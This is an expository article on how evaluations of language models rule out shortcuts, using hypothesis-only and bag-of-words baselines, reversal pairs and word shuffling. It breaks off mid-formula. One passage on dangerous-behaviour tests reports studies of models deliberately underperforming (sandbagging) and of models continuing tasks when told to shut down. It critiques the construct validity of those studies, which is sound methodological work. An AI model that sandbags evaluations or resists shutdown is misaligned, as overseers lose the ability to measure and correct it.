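# How evaluations of language models rule out shortcuts with bag-of-words baselines, plausible reversals and ambiguous reconstructions

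## Shortcuts, control conditions and the argument they support

Researchers measure what a language model can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and reporting the share it gets right. A high score doesn't always reflect the ability readers tend to infer from it, such as understanding sentences or doing arithmetic. A model can sometimes reach the right answers through a shortcut, for example by relying on which words occur in a question and ignoring their order. Evaluation designers therefore add control conditions, which are extra versions of the test, or extra systems run on it, that show how well the shortcut alone can score.

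In natural language inference, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must label the hypothesis as entailed by the premise (definitely true if the premise is), contradicted by it, or neutral. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains more than 550,000 such pairs. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses after reading an image caption, producing one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on the hypotheses alone, using counts of single words and adjacent word pairs. Without the premises, the classifier could not do the task as defined, but it still labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for giving every item the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied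 sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

The clues came from the crowd workers' habits. Many workers used a negation to contradict a caption, so *nobody*, *no* and *never* became clues to contradiction. So did *sleeping*, which rules out almost any activity a caption might describe, and *cat*, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. *Animal*, *instrument* and *outdoors* were clues to entailment, because replacing a specific word with a general one is an easy way to write something that must be true. Neutral hypotheses tended to contain *tall*, *sad* or *because*, since workers added a detail or a motive that the caption left open. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts. Filtering does not easily remove them, because they are a skew in the whole collection and each item can still be correct. Deleting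 every contradiction that contains *no*, for example, would make the word a clue that the label is not contradiction.

SNLI was not a freak. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on hypotheses alone for ten inference datasets and beat the commonest label on six of them, with 69.0% on SNLI. To find the clues they computed, for each word $w$ and label $l$,

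$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)},$$

the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label. For *nobody* and contradiction in SNLI the figure was 1.00, over 52 occurrences. Other datasets leaked in other ways. In one that its makers had built by automatic word substitution, ungrammatical hypotheses were mostly the non-entailed ones, and the network seems to have picked this up.

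Having language models write the hypotheses did not reduce the bias. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the model-written hypotheses, well above their scores on the human-written corpus. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions.

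### What makes something a control

A *shortcut heuristic* is a rule that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. One example is the rule "answer *contradiction* if the hypothesis contains *nobody*". Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to measure. In one of the ten datasets, Poliak and colleagues found that their network correctly judged, without seeing a premise, that experts were sentient and a campaign was not. Such knowledge should earn credit in a test of world knowledge, but it is a shortcut in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, because the network can answer without using the premise.

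A *baseline* is a comparison system whose score helps readers interpret the model's. The simplest baseline guesses without using the input, and its expected score is the *chance level*. On SNLI, which has three labels, random guessing scores a third on average and always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%, so a model should be compared with the higher figure. A *partial-input baseline* receives only part of each item, as the hypothesis-only classifier did. On multiple-choice tests, it usually receives the answer options without the question. Current models need only a prompt to serve as this kind of baseline. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, has a model answer from the options using any strategy it can and then guess the missing question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models that reason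 before answering can still succeed without the question on modern benchmarks, and by a wider margin than earlier models, though some of that success draws on skills a test designer might want to measure.

A *control condition* is a version of the test, or a comparison system, for which a named shortcut predicts a different score from the ability being tested. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into Easy items, which their premise-blind classifier had labelled correctly, and Hard items, which it had mislabelled. A model that followed only the classifier's rule would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. A model that compared the two sentences should do about equally well on both sets, unless the Hard items are also difficult for some unrelated reason. The best system they tested, a neural network called DIIN, scored 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. These scores match neither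 prediction, and the drop suggests that the system relied on the artifacts for part of its score.

Making a test harder does not turn it into a control. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, recall Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that stamped out the answers to sums. Its trainer was unknowingly cueing it by exhaling. Harder sums would not have exposed this as long as the trainer could work them out, but a questioner who did not know the answers would have exposed it even with the easiest sums.

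The same confusion can arise with benchmarks. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote inference items over three rounds to defeat strong models of the time. In the second and third rounds RoBERTa, then a leading model, scored 43.3% and 43.0% when trained on this data. A version trained and tested on hypotheses alone scored 42.6% and 41.5%. The test was so hard that RoBERTa scored only slightly higher with the premise than without it.

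An adversarial example is an input that someone has found or built because a system gets it wrong. In 2017, Jia and Liang built such examples by inserting simple distracting sentences into reading passages, and the scores of the top question-answering systems fell drastically. These failures show where a system breaks, but they do not by themselves show which rule it was following, because nobody has worked out in advance what score a given rule would get on those inputs.

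### The inference, premise by premise

The argument that a control supports has a short form:

1. A system using only heuristic *h* would score at most *s* on this test.
2. The model scored reliably above *s*.
3. So the model does not use *h* alone.

The logic is sound, but most of the difficulty lies in establishing the number *s*. To defend it, an evaluator has to state *h* precisely enough to run it or to calculate its best possible score. "Use anything in the hypothesis and nothing in the premise" describes a huge class of possible programs, and a trained classifier gives only a lower limit on the best score in that class, while the argument needs an upper limit. On SNLI, fastText reached 67.0% and the network of Poliak and colleagues 69.0%. Proebsting and Poliak trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on the same portion of SNLI and got 64% from a simple word-count method and 72% from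 BERT, a pretrained neural network. A full model that scored 70% would beat fastText but not BERT. The practical remedy is to run the strongest baseline available, though for systems that ignore word order, evaluators can sometimes calculate the upper limit directly.

"Reliably" is a statistical requirement. If *h* really scores *s*, its measured score on $n$ independent items will vary with a standard error of about

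$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

With *s* at 67% and 10,000 items, roughly the size of the SNLI test set, the standard error is about half a percentage point. DIIN's overall score of 86.5% is about forty standard errors above *s*. With 100 items the standard error is nearly five points, and a score of 73% would be weak evidence that a model does better than *s*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

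DIIN got 86.5% of items right and the premise-blind classifier got 67%, so DIIN must have correctly answered at least 19.5% of all items where the classifier failed. (Based on the Hard score, the actual figure is 24%.) The classifier's rule alone therefore cannot explain DIIN's score, though DIIN may still have used that rule, or one like it, for many of its other right answers.

The 24 items don't have to reflect inference either. Gururangan and colleagues also found that in 8.8% of entailed SNLI pairs, every word of the hypothesis already occurs in the premise, compared with only 0.2% of neutral and contradictory pairs. If the three labels are equally common, the rule "answer *entailment* whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words" would be right about 96% of the time it applied. The rule covers only a few items, but it requires no understanding of how the words fit together,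 and no hypothesis-only baseline could have caught it because it uses both sentences. Excluding one heuristic does not exclude the others, and no one has the complete list of alternatives needed to conclude that the model understands.

A narrow conclusion can still be useful. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on medical exam questions and considered whether they do well by rebuilding the question from the answer options. The strongest models could rebuild about 25% of hidden questions. If rebuilding explained the scores, accuracy should fall sharply on the questions a model cannot rebuild, which make up between 73.2% and 90.7% of the total, depending on the model. Accuracy on those questions stayed close to each model's overall score. This is good evidence against rebuilding as the main explanation, but it doesn't show whether models use cues in the options without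 rebuilding the question.

### When behaviour is evidence of an ability

Psychologists faced this measurement problem earlier, because they cannot observe a personality trait directly, only answers to a questionnaire. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl used the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures the trait, or "construct", it claims to. Bean and colleagues apply the idea to language models. By their definition, a benchmark has construct validity to the degree that its scores support claims about the phenomenon it stands for. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that people outside the field want to know whether a model can do mathematics, and hardly any of them care how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

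Two standard checks are convergent validity (does the score agree with other measures of the same ability?) and discriminant validity (does it stay separate from measures of different ones?). Controls for shortcuts belong with the discriminant check, and a little probability shows why they matter so much. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{ability})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no ability})}.$$

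Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have the ability or only a shortcut. If a model with the ability passes 95% of the time and one with only the shortcut passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the evaluator's confidence that the model has the ability from 50% to about 51%. If a control cuts the shortcut's pass rate to 5%, the same pass raises that confidence from 50% to 95%, because a model with only the shortcut would now usually fail.

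Some critics want a stricter rule, on which behaviour is no evidence of an ability unless there is an independent theoretical reason to think the system could have it, such as a link between its words and the things they refer to. They worry that people are too quick to see minds in things. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues that the rule defeats itself when stated in terms of probability. Suppose success on a test is good evidence of the ability in systems with the relevant theoretical feature, and no evidence in systems without it. For success to leave the overall probability of the ability unchanged, it must make the system *less* likely to have the feature. Failing the test would then be evidence for the feature, which is absurd. This argument seems right, but it doesn't resolve the critics' underlying worry, which better controls would have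 to address.

In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) examines a long-standing family of tests in which a system must work out which expressions refer to the same thing, such as "Robert" and "he". Different datasets defined the task differently and ranked the same systems in different orders, a failure of convergent validity. Language models from 2024 and earlier did well on the standard versions but often made mistakes when Porada slightly changed the context.

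Tests for dangerous behaviour in AI systems raise the same issue with more at stake. One well-known study of "sandbagging", deliberate underperformance on a test, instructed or trained models to answer certain hazardous questions wrongly and found that they did. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, object that models' tendency to follow instructions could also explain this result. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reached a similar verdict in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, where they graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They gave 25 ratings, since some studies covered several properties, and judged construct validity insufficient in three cases, including the sandbagging study. They found a related problem in work on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances,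 because a model that recognises a public benchmark as a test may simply have memorised it.

Summerfield and colleagues also sketch a control for experiments on shutdown. In some of these experiments, a model is told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. The control would pose a similar conflict in a setting unrelated to shutdown, by instructing the model to recommend one dessert and giving it information that another is better. If the model wavers just as often over dessert, its wavering over shutdown is not evidence of a drive to keep running.

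## Bag-of-words baselines as a check on the test

A *bag of words* records which words a text contains and how often each occurs, but not their order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same bag, with *the* twice and *dog*, *bit* and *man* once each. A *bag-of-words baseline* is a system given only the bag, and evaluators run one on a test to find out how well a system can score without word order. Its score is only a lower limit on what such systems can achieve, but an evaluator who controls the test sentences can also calculate the highest score any of them could get.

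### The ceiling for a system that ignores order

*On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) gives the standard definition of a function that ignores order. Its output is the same for every permutation $\pi$ of its inputs:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_M) = f(x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(M)}).$$

If the inputs are the words of a text, the output can depend only on the bag $b$, so we can write it as $f(b)$. Two texts with the same bag get the same answer, so if their right answers differ, the system must get at least one wrong.

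To find the best possible score, take one bag at a time. Let $P(b)$ be the share of test items with bag $b$, and $P(l \mid b)$ the share of those items whose right label is $l$. An order-blind system gives all of them the same label, and its best choice is the commonest one. Adding up over bags gives

$$\text{accuracy}(f) = \sum_b P(b)\,P(f(b) \mid b) \;\le\; \sum_b P(b)\,\max_l P(l \mid b).$$

The right-hand side is the *bag-of-words ceiling*, the highest accuracy that a system that ignores word order could reach on the test. A system reaches it by always picking the most common label for each bag. Choosing among labels at random can't do better on average, because the expected accuracy for each bag is then a weighted average of the labels' shares, which can't exceed the largest share.

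Suppose a true-or-false test has 100 items. Sixty of them form 30 reversal pairs with opposite labels, such as "the nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse", each with the claim that the nurse made the call. The other 40 items have bags that occur with one label only. On the pairs, an order-blind system gets one member right and the other wrong, for 50%. On the rest it could get everything right. The ceiling is

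$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7.$$

A system that ignores word order could therefore score 70%, although chance is 50%. With 100 items, the standard error at chance is five points, so a score of 70% would be four standard errors above guessing and still be no evidence that a model used word order. A score of 85% would be evidence, because at most 40 of the right answers can come from the 40 single-label items. The model must have got at least 45 of the 60 reversal items right, where an order-blind system gets 30.

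The evaluator also has to specify which reorderings the baseline ignores. When an item has a premise and a hypothesis, a baseline can keep the two sentences separate and ignore order only within each. Pooling all the words in one bag discards more information, so it can lower the ceiling but not raise it. A classifier that counts adjacent word pairs can beat the ceiling because it is not order-blind. It treats "dog bit" and "bit dog" as different pairs. The fastText classifier that Gururangan and colleagues ran on SNLI counted such pairs.

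On many existing tests, few items have the same bag of words as another item. If none do, each bag occurs with only one label and the formula gives 100%. This is correct, since a system could answer every item from the words alone, but it is useless as a limit. The system could even put the words back into a likely order first, as Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) did with a language model in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, because it would still start from the bag. To get a low ceiling, designers have to include items that have the same bag but different labels. For other tests, evaluators can only run baselines and see how high they score.

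### From word counts to shuffled BERT

The simplest baseline counts the words and passes the counts to a linear classifier, which learns a weight for each word and adds up the weights. Many versions use TF-IDF, which scales the counts so that words found in few documents matter more.

With a classifier of this kind, Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular corpus of genuine and fake news articles. Verma first removed topic labels, duplicate articles and the name of the news agency that had supplied the genuine articles. The classifier still reached an F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, of 0.98 out of 1. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights only lowered it to 0.93. On a separate collection of fact-checked claims, though, the classifier ranked true and false statements barely better than chance. All the genuine articles came from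 one newswire and the fake ones from other publishers, so the classifier had mostly learned to recognise house style. (It also counted adjacent word pairs, so it had a little information about order.)

Bag-of-words baselines can expose flaws in tests that don't involve grammar, such as tests of membership-inference attacks. These attacks try to tell whether a given text was in a language model's training data, usually by querying the model. Evaluating an attack requires texts that were in the data ("members") and texts that weren't. In the WikiMIA dataset, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 or later. The best published attack picked out 43.2% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a bag-of-words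 classifier on part of the dataset, without querying any model. It picked out 94.7% of the held-out members at the same false-positive rate.

Baselines using word counts, dates or a few telltale terms beat the best published attack on all eight datasets examined. In one dataset, the two groups were research papers posted in February and March 2023. Even with only a month between them, the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term tied to a conference deadline that month. *SoK* (2024), which appeared in the same week, independently used bag-of-words classifiers to find such differences in six datasets.

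These results discredit the tests, but they don't establish how the attacks worked. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that a successful baseline on restricted input shows that a cue exists, not that a model uses it. Das and colleagues conclude only that the attacks may have been picking up differences between the texts, so the attacks' scores are not evidence of a leak from the training data.

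Averaged word vectors are another common baseline. Each word has a vector, a list of numbers learned from the company it keeps in a large corpus, and the baseline represents a sentence by the average of its words' vectors. In principle, adding up codes for words need not lose anything except their order. *Deep Sets* (2017) proves that any order-blind function of a set with countable elements has the form

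$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big),$$

where $\phi$ turns each element into a number and $\rho$ works on the total. The proof numbers the possible elements and gives element $c$ the code $4^{-c}$. If *dog*, *bit* and *man* have the codes 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, they add up to 21/64 in any order, and no other set of words has that total. The same code works for bags as long as no word occurs more than three times.

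Ordinary word vectors don't have this guarantee, and averaging them discards the length of the sentence. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, warn that an averaged-vector baseline may therefore lose some information about the words, so a system that beats it hasn't necessarily used word order. For example, their own baseline received both sentences of each SNLI item and scored 54.0%, well below the 64% that Proebsting and Poliak got from word counts on the hypotheses alone.

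Hessel and Schofield (2021) built a much stronger baseline from BERT, then a standard starting point for language tasks. In *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, they fine-tuned it on shuffled text and named the result BoW-BERT. They lowercased each text, removed punctuation and put the words in random order. They reshuffled the training texts on every pass and gave each test text one fixed shuffle. BERT takes word positions as input, so its output can vary with the shuffle. But the shuffle carries no information about the original order, so on average BoW-BERT can't beat the bag-of-words ceiling either.

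Hessel and Schofield compared BoW-BERT with ordinary fine-tuned BERT and with averaged vectors on GLUE, a suite of English tasks. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on CoLA, where the score is a correlation multiplied by 100 and a system with no skill gets zero.

| Task | What it asks | Averaged vectors | BoW-BERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it or neither? | 56.0 | 79.8 | 84.2 |
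| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 79.1 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 72.1 | 86.2 | 90.6 |
| SST-2 | Is the review positive or negative? | 80.0 | 86.7 | 92.6 |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 73.4 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| RTE | Does one text entail the other? | 54.1 | 60.4 | 68.4 |
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.0 | 14.3 | 50.7 |

On MultiNLI, BoW-BERT scored almost 24 points higher than averaged word vectors, which scored 56.0% on the same bags of words, and only 4.4 points lower than BERT. Treating 56.0% as the limit for words alone would have attributed 28 points of BERT's score to sentence structure. Even the 4.4-point gap may not reflect word order, because a better bag-of-words model might score above BERT's 84.2%. BoW-BERT's score collapsed only on CoLA, as one would expect on a test of grammar.

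GLUE also has a diagnostic set, which sorts items by the kind of language they involve. There BoW-BERT did much worse than BERT on double negation, with a correlation of −4.3 against 31.7, and on quantifiers such as *all* and *some*, with 46.1 against 61.8. But on the broad category that covers how verbs combine with their subjects and objects, the two were level, at 39.1 and 39.2. Either those items mostly don't require word order, or BERT wasn't making use of it where they did. (Shuffling the input of a model already trained on normal text is a different experiment, which checks the model's use of order and not the test's need for it.)

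A bigger network isn't always a stronger baseline. When Hessel and Schofield tested models on sorting medical transcripts into 40 categories, averaged word vectors were right 39.4% of the time, BoW-BERT 34.3%, and BERT with the words in order 30.1%. The transcripts averaged 578 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than the texts in their other classification tasks.

Finding the strongest baseline can take trial and error. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to detect high-stakes conversations. For the baseline, the researchers tried plain word counts and TF-IDF with two kinds of linear classifier and kept the best combination, which did clearly worse than the probe.

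### When a baseline scores at chance

A baseline may score at chance because the words carry no information about the label, or because this particular baseline couldn't extract the information they carry.

An example by Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, shows how large the difference can be. They add one of three code words (A, C or E) to each premise and one of three others (B, D or F) to each hypothesis, and the combination gives away the label:

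| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so a baseline that sees only one of the sentences can't use its code word to predict the label. Feng and colleagues designed the example to defeat such baselines, but some that see every word also fail. If the nine combinations are equally common and there are no other clues, logistic regression on word counts will give every code word a weight of zero and get a third of the answers right. However, the bag of words fully determines the label, so a small neural network could score 100% by memorising the nine pairs.

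Something similar happens in real data. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised it to 74.6%. One of the newly solved items had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the added noun *camera*. A camera does not contradict crying, but children in the training captions tended to smile at cameras.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, put the dependence on the baseline into a formula. For a family $\mathcal{V}$ of models, they measure the uncertainty that remains about label $Y$ after the best model in the family has seen input $X$:

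$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right].$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the right label. The *usable information* in the input is the number of bits by which the input reduces uncertainty about the label. Enlarging the family of models can't increase the uncertainty that remains, since the old models are still available. A larger family may therefore still succeed with the same words when a linear classifier fails.

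Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI items whose words had been shuffled, and found that the shuffled items kept between 92% and 95% of the usable information in the originals, depending on the label. For entailment, usable information fell from 1.188 bits to 1.130. On the same corpus, the averaged vectors of Dasgupta and colleagues had scored 54.0%.

### A controlled test of sentence vectors

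In the years before BERT, many systems turned a whole sentence into a single vector, and researchers wanted to know what information that vector held. In 2016, Adi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of two words came first in a sentence, given the sentence's vector and the two words. The classifier scored 70% even when the sentence vector was an average of word vectors, which can't record word order. Guessing would score 50%.

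This is probably because words have habitual positions. Given *dogs* and *bark*, most people would guess that *dogs* came first without seeing the sentence. A model given only the bag of words could therefore score well above 50%, so a sequence model's score on the same task would have been hard to interpret.

Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, tried to remove such regularities. They wrote a program to generate sentences with specified properties, including active or passive voice and relative clauses. It used only nouns for people, such as *professor*, *student* and *lawyer*, and verbs that could take any of them as subject or object. A professor could help a student as easily as the reverse, so the classifier should not have been able to work out who helped whom just from which words occurred.

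In the semantic role task, the classifier received a sentence vector, a noun and a verb, and had to decide whether the noun was the agent of the verb, the one doing the action. In the negation task, each sentence had two verbs and one negation, and the classifier had to decide whether a given verb was negated. Ettinger and colleagues put varying strings of adverbs before the verbs, as in "not actually helping", so that the negation wouldn't always be next to its verb. In an order task, the classifier had to decide whether a noun came before a verb. In two content tasks, it had to decide only whether one or two given words were in the sentence.

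Each task had 4,000 training items and 1,000 test items. For the role task, the noun-verb combinations in the test never appeared in training, so the classifier couldn't memorise that professors usually do the helping. For negation, the researchers held out some adverbs from training. They also replaced the sentence vectors with random ones, then did the same with the vectors that identified the words in question. Accuracy fell to chance both times, so neither input was enough without the other.

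Ettinger and colleagues used averaged word vectors as a final check. Averaging discards word order, so a score above chance on a task that required word order would show that the words still contained clues. The researchers could then change the sentences. They compared the averages with four sequence models, which read a sentence word by word. SDAE had learned to restore sentences from damaged copies, the two Skip-Thought models to predict neighbouring sentences, and InferSent to label SNLI items. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

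| Task | Averaged word vectors | SDAE | Skip-Thought, one direction | Skip-Thought, both directions | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic role | 51.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 50.1 |
| Negation | 50.9 | 99.0 | 96.6 | 74.7 | 97.2 |
| Order | 55.0 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 88.7 | 86.4 |
| One word present | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Two words present | 97.1 | 79.8 | 88.1 | 79.4 | 70.1 |

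With 1,000 items, the standard error at 50% is about 1.6 points. The baseline's 51.3% on semantic role and 50.9% on negation are within one standard error of chance. Its 55.0% on order is more than three standard errors above chance, which Ettinger and colleagues traced to a slight bias in the data. The bias most likely arose because they had asked only about the order of a noun and a verb, never two nouns. The sequence models scored at least 31 points higher than the baseline on order, far more than a bias of this size could explain.

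The baseline identified which words were present almost perfectly on the content tasks, so missing word information doesn't explain its failures on roles and negation. Those failures don't show, however, that every order-blind system would be limited to 50%. One of Ettinger and colleagues' sentences is "the scientist that the professors met is dancing". *Is* requires a singular subject, and *scientist* is the only singular noun, so the scientist is dancing in any grammatical arrangement of those words. An order-blind system that used agreement could have answered this item correctly, and with enough items like it, such a system could score above chance. The averaged vectors evidently didn't capture this cue, but a sequence model might have, which makes it harder to tell what the scores of 62% to 64% on semantic role reflect. Ettinger and colleagues took them as signs of a modest amount of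 role information at best.

Three of the sequence models scored above 96% on negation, which was surprisingly high given their results on roles. The researchers suspected that these models used a shortcut, simply linking a negation to the next verb and ignoring any words in between. The two-directional Skip-Thought model's score of only 74.7% fits this guess, because half of its vector came from reading the sentence backwards, where the verb comes before the negation. The smaller size of each half could also explain the low score. The bag-of-words baseline could not detect this shortcut, because finding the next verb depends on word order, which the baseline ignores.

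Later models have done better on roles, though not uniformly. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, all released between 2018 and 2023. They used sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author", where either person could plausibly have done the saving. All four models represented this sentence internally as more similar to "the author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles, than to "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps them. People judged the sentence with the same roles to be more similar. A linear classifier trained on the models' hidden units found little information about roles. But some of BERT's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, did capture roles across a dozen sentence structures, so the classifier's failure on the hidden units did not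 mean that BERT lacked the information. The researchers could not run the attention analysis on the other three models, whose heads relate each word only to earlier ones.

### Balanced words and known probabilities

Dasgupta and colleagues took a more direct approach and designed a test that limits the score of any system that ignores word order. Every premise in their set of about 44,000 sentence pairs is a comparison, such as "the woman is more cheerful than the man". One type of hypothesis repeats the premise, and another swaps the two people, which turns entailment into contradiction while keeping the same words. Two other types of pair use *less* or *not* in the hypothesis and also come in reordered versions with opposite labels. Half of the pairs are entailments and half are contradictions, so a system that ignores word order cannot score above 50%.

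Their averaged-vector classifier, trained on SNLI, scored 50.0% on the simple type, 49.0% with *not* and 30.2% with *less*. The last score is far below the 50% expected from guessing because the classifier had learned three labels, one of which, *neutral*, is never right on this test. Whenever it answered *neutral*, it got both versions of an item wrong, and otherwise it got exactly one right. A score of 30.2% therefore means that it answered *neutral* for about 40% of the items with *less*.

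InferSent, which had scored 84.8% on SNLI, scored 50.4%, 50.4% and 45.2% on the simple, *less* and *not* types. All three scores are compatible with ignoring word order, but InferSent did not ignore it entirely. On the *not* type, it answered "entailment" more often for true contradictions than for true entailments, whereas a model that ignored order would have treated the two alike. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore recommend directly comparing a model's answers across the reordered versions, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model ignores word order or responds to it incorrectly.

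Most of InferSent's mistakes fit two known shortcuts in SNLI, predicting entailment from word overlap and contradiction from negation. After retraining on SNLI and 40,000 of the comparisons, InferSent scored over 99% on unseen comparisons and did as well as before on SNLI. Its architecture could therefore use word order, but its original training data had rarely required it.

Artificial languages allow a still more exact calculation, because the researcher knows how likely each sentence is. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, used a small invented grammar with a fixed probability for every rule. The task was to fill in words hidden from a sentence. From the grammar they worked out how likely each completion $y$ was, given the visible words $x$ in order. Then they sorted the visible words alphabetically, so that all contexts with the same bag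 became identical, and added up the probabilities. In effect this gives

$$p_u(y \mid b) = \frac{\sum_{x \in b} p(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{x \in b} p(x)},$$

where the sums run over all orderings $x$ of the bag $b$. No order-blind system can predict better, on average, than one that outputs these probabilities. Picking the likeliest completion for each bag would give the ceiling on accuracy. The figures are very close estimates and not strictly exact, since Lasri and colleagues stopped generating sentences once they had covered three quarters of the total probability.

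They then trained two versions of BERT on the language, one of them without the position codes that mark each word's place. With one word hidden, order hardly mattered and both versions did about equally well. As they hid more words, the probabilities that took order into account diverged from those that ignored it. Normal BERT stayed close to the probabilities that used order, and the version without position codes stayed close to those that didn't. So on this language the baseline was near the best that a system ignoring word order could do, which nobody can confirm for BoW-BERT on GLUE.

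Removing position codes would not work as a control on most current language models. These models process text from left to right, and Lasri and colleagues note earlier findings that such models can recover a word's position without the codes by inferring how many words came before it. Sorting the words alphabetically before giving them to the model is safer, because any two texts with the same bag of words then become the same input.

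Nobody knows the true probability of each English sentence, and Lasri and colleagues doubt that their method would transfer easily to English. Their invented language also had completely fixed word order, whereas every natural language allows some freedom. With real sentences, an evaluator can still know the best score a bag-of-words model could reach by pairing items as Dasgupta and colleagues did, but only for the kinds of sentence that still make sense when their words are rearranged.

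## Shuffling the words as a check on the model

To check how a particular model reached its answers, researchers scramble the words it receives and see whether its answers change. A bag-of-words baseline isn't enough for this check, because a model may use word order even on a test that doesn't require it.

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it on QNLI, the GLUE task of judging whether a passage answers a question. It scored 92.7% on normal items, compared with 92.6% for a RoBERTa without the extra training. But when the researchers shuffled the words in the questions that each model had answered correctly, the model with the extra training still got only 82.4% right, while the ordinary RoBERTa got 91.1%. A bag-of-words baseline could not have revealed this difference, because both models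 were tested on the same items.

### Test time, fine-tuning and pretraining

Researchers can shuffle text at three stages, and unchanged accuracy means something different at each. In test-time shuffling, a model is trained on normal text and tested on scrambled text. If its accuracy doesn't drop, its answers didn't depend on the order in which it received the words. It may have ignored order, or it may have rebuilt the original order from the words, since *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* found that shuffling caused little or no loss when a language model first inferred the order.

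In the fine-tuning variant, researchers take a normally pretrained model and shuffle the words in its fine-tuning examples. Hessel and Schofield shuffled the test items too, which made their model, BoW-BERT, a bag-of-words baseline. If the test items stay in normal order, unchanged accuracy means the model could learn the task without word order in its examples, though it may still use what it learned about order in pretraining.

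In the pretraining variant, researchers pretrain a model on text with shuffled words, then fine-tune and test it on normal sentences. If the model is as accurate as one pretrained on normal text, it didn't need to learn word order during pretraining, either because the task doesn't require it or because fine-tuning taught the model enough.

Lower accuracy after shuffling is harder to interpret. Scrambled text is unlike the text most models learn from, and a model may do worse for that reason alone. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that shuffling a language model's input almost always lowered accuracy, and suggested this explanation.

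### Scrambled test items

Pham and colleagues tested BERT and two of its relatives on six GLUE tasks with two possible answers each. They kept only items that a model had answered correctly and balanced the two labels, so accuracy started at 100% and chance was 50%. Then they shuffled one sentence in each item. If $p$ is the accuracy afterwards, their word-order sensitivity score is

$$s = \frac{100 - p}{100 - 50},$$

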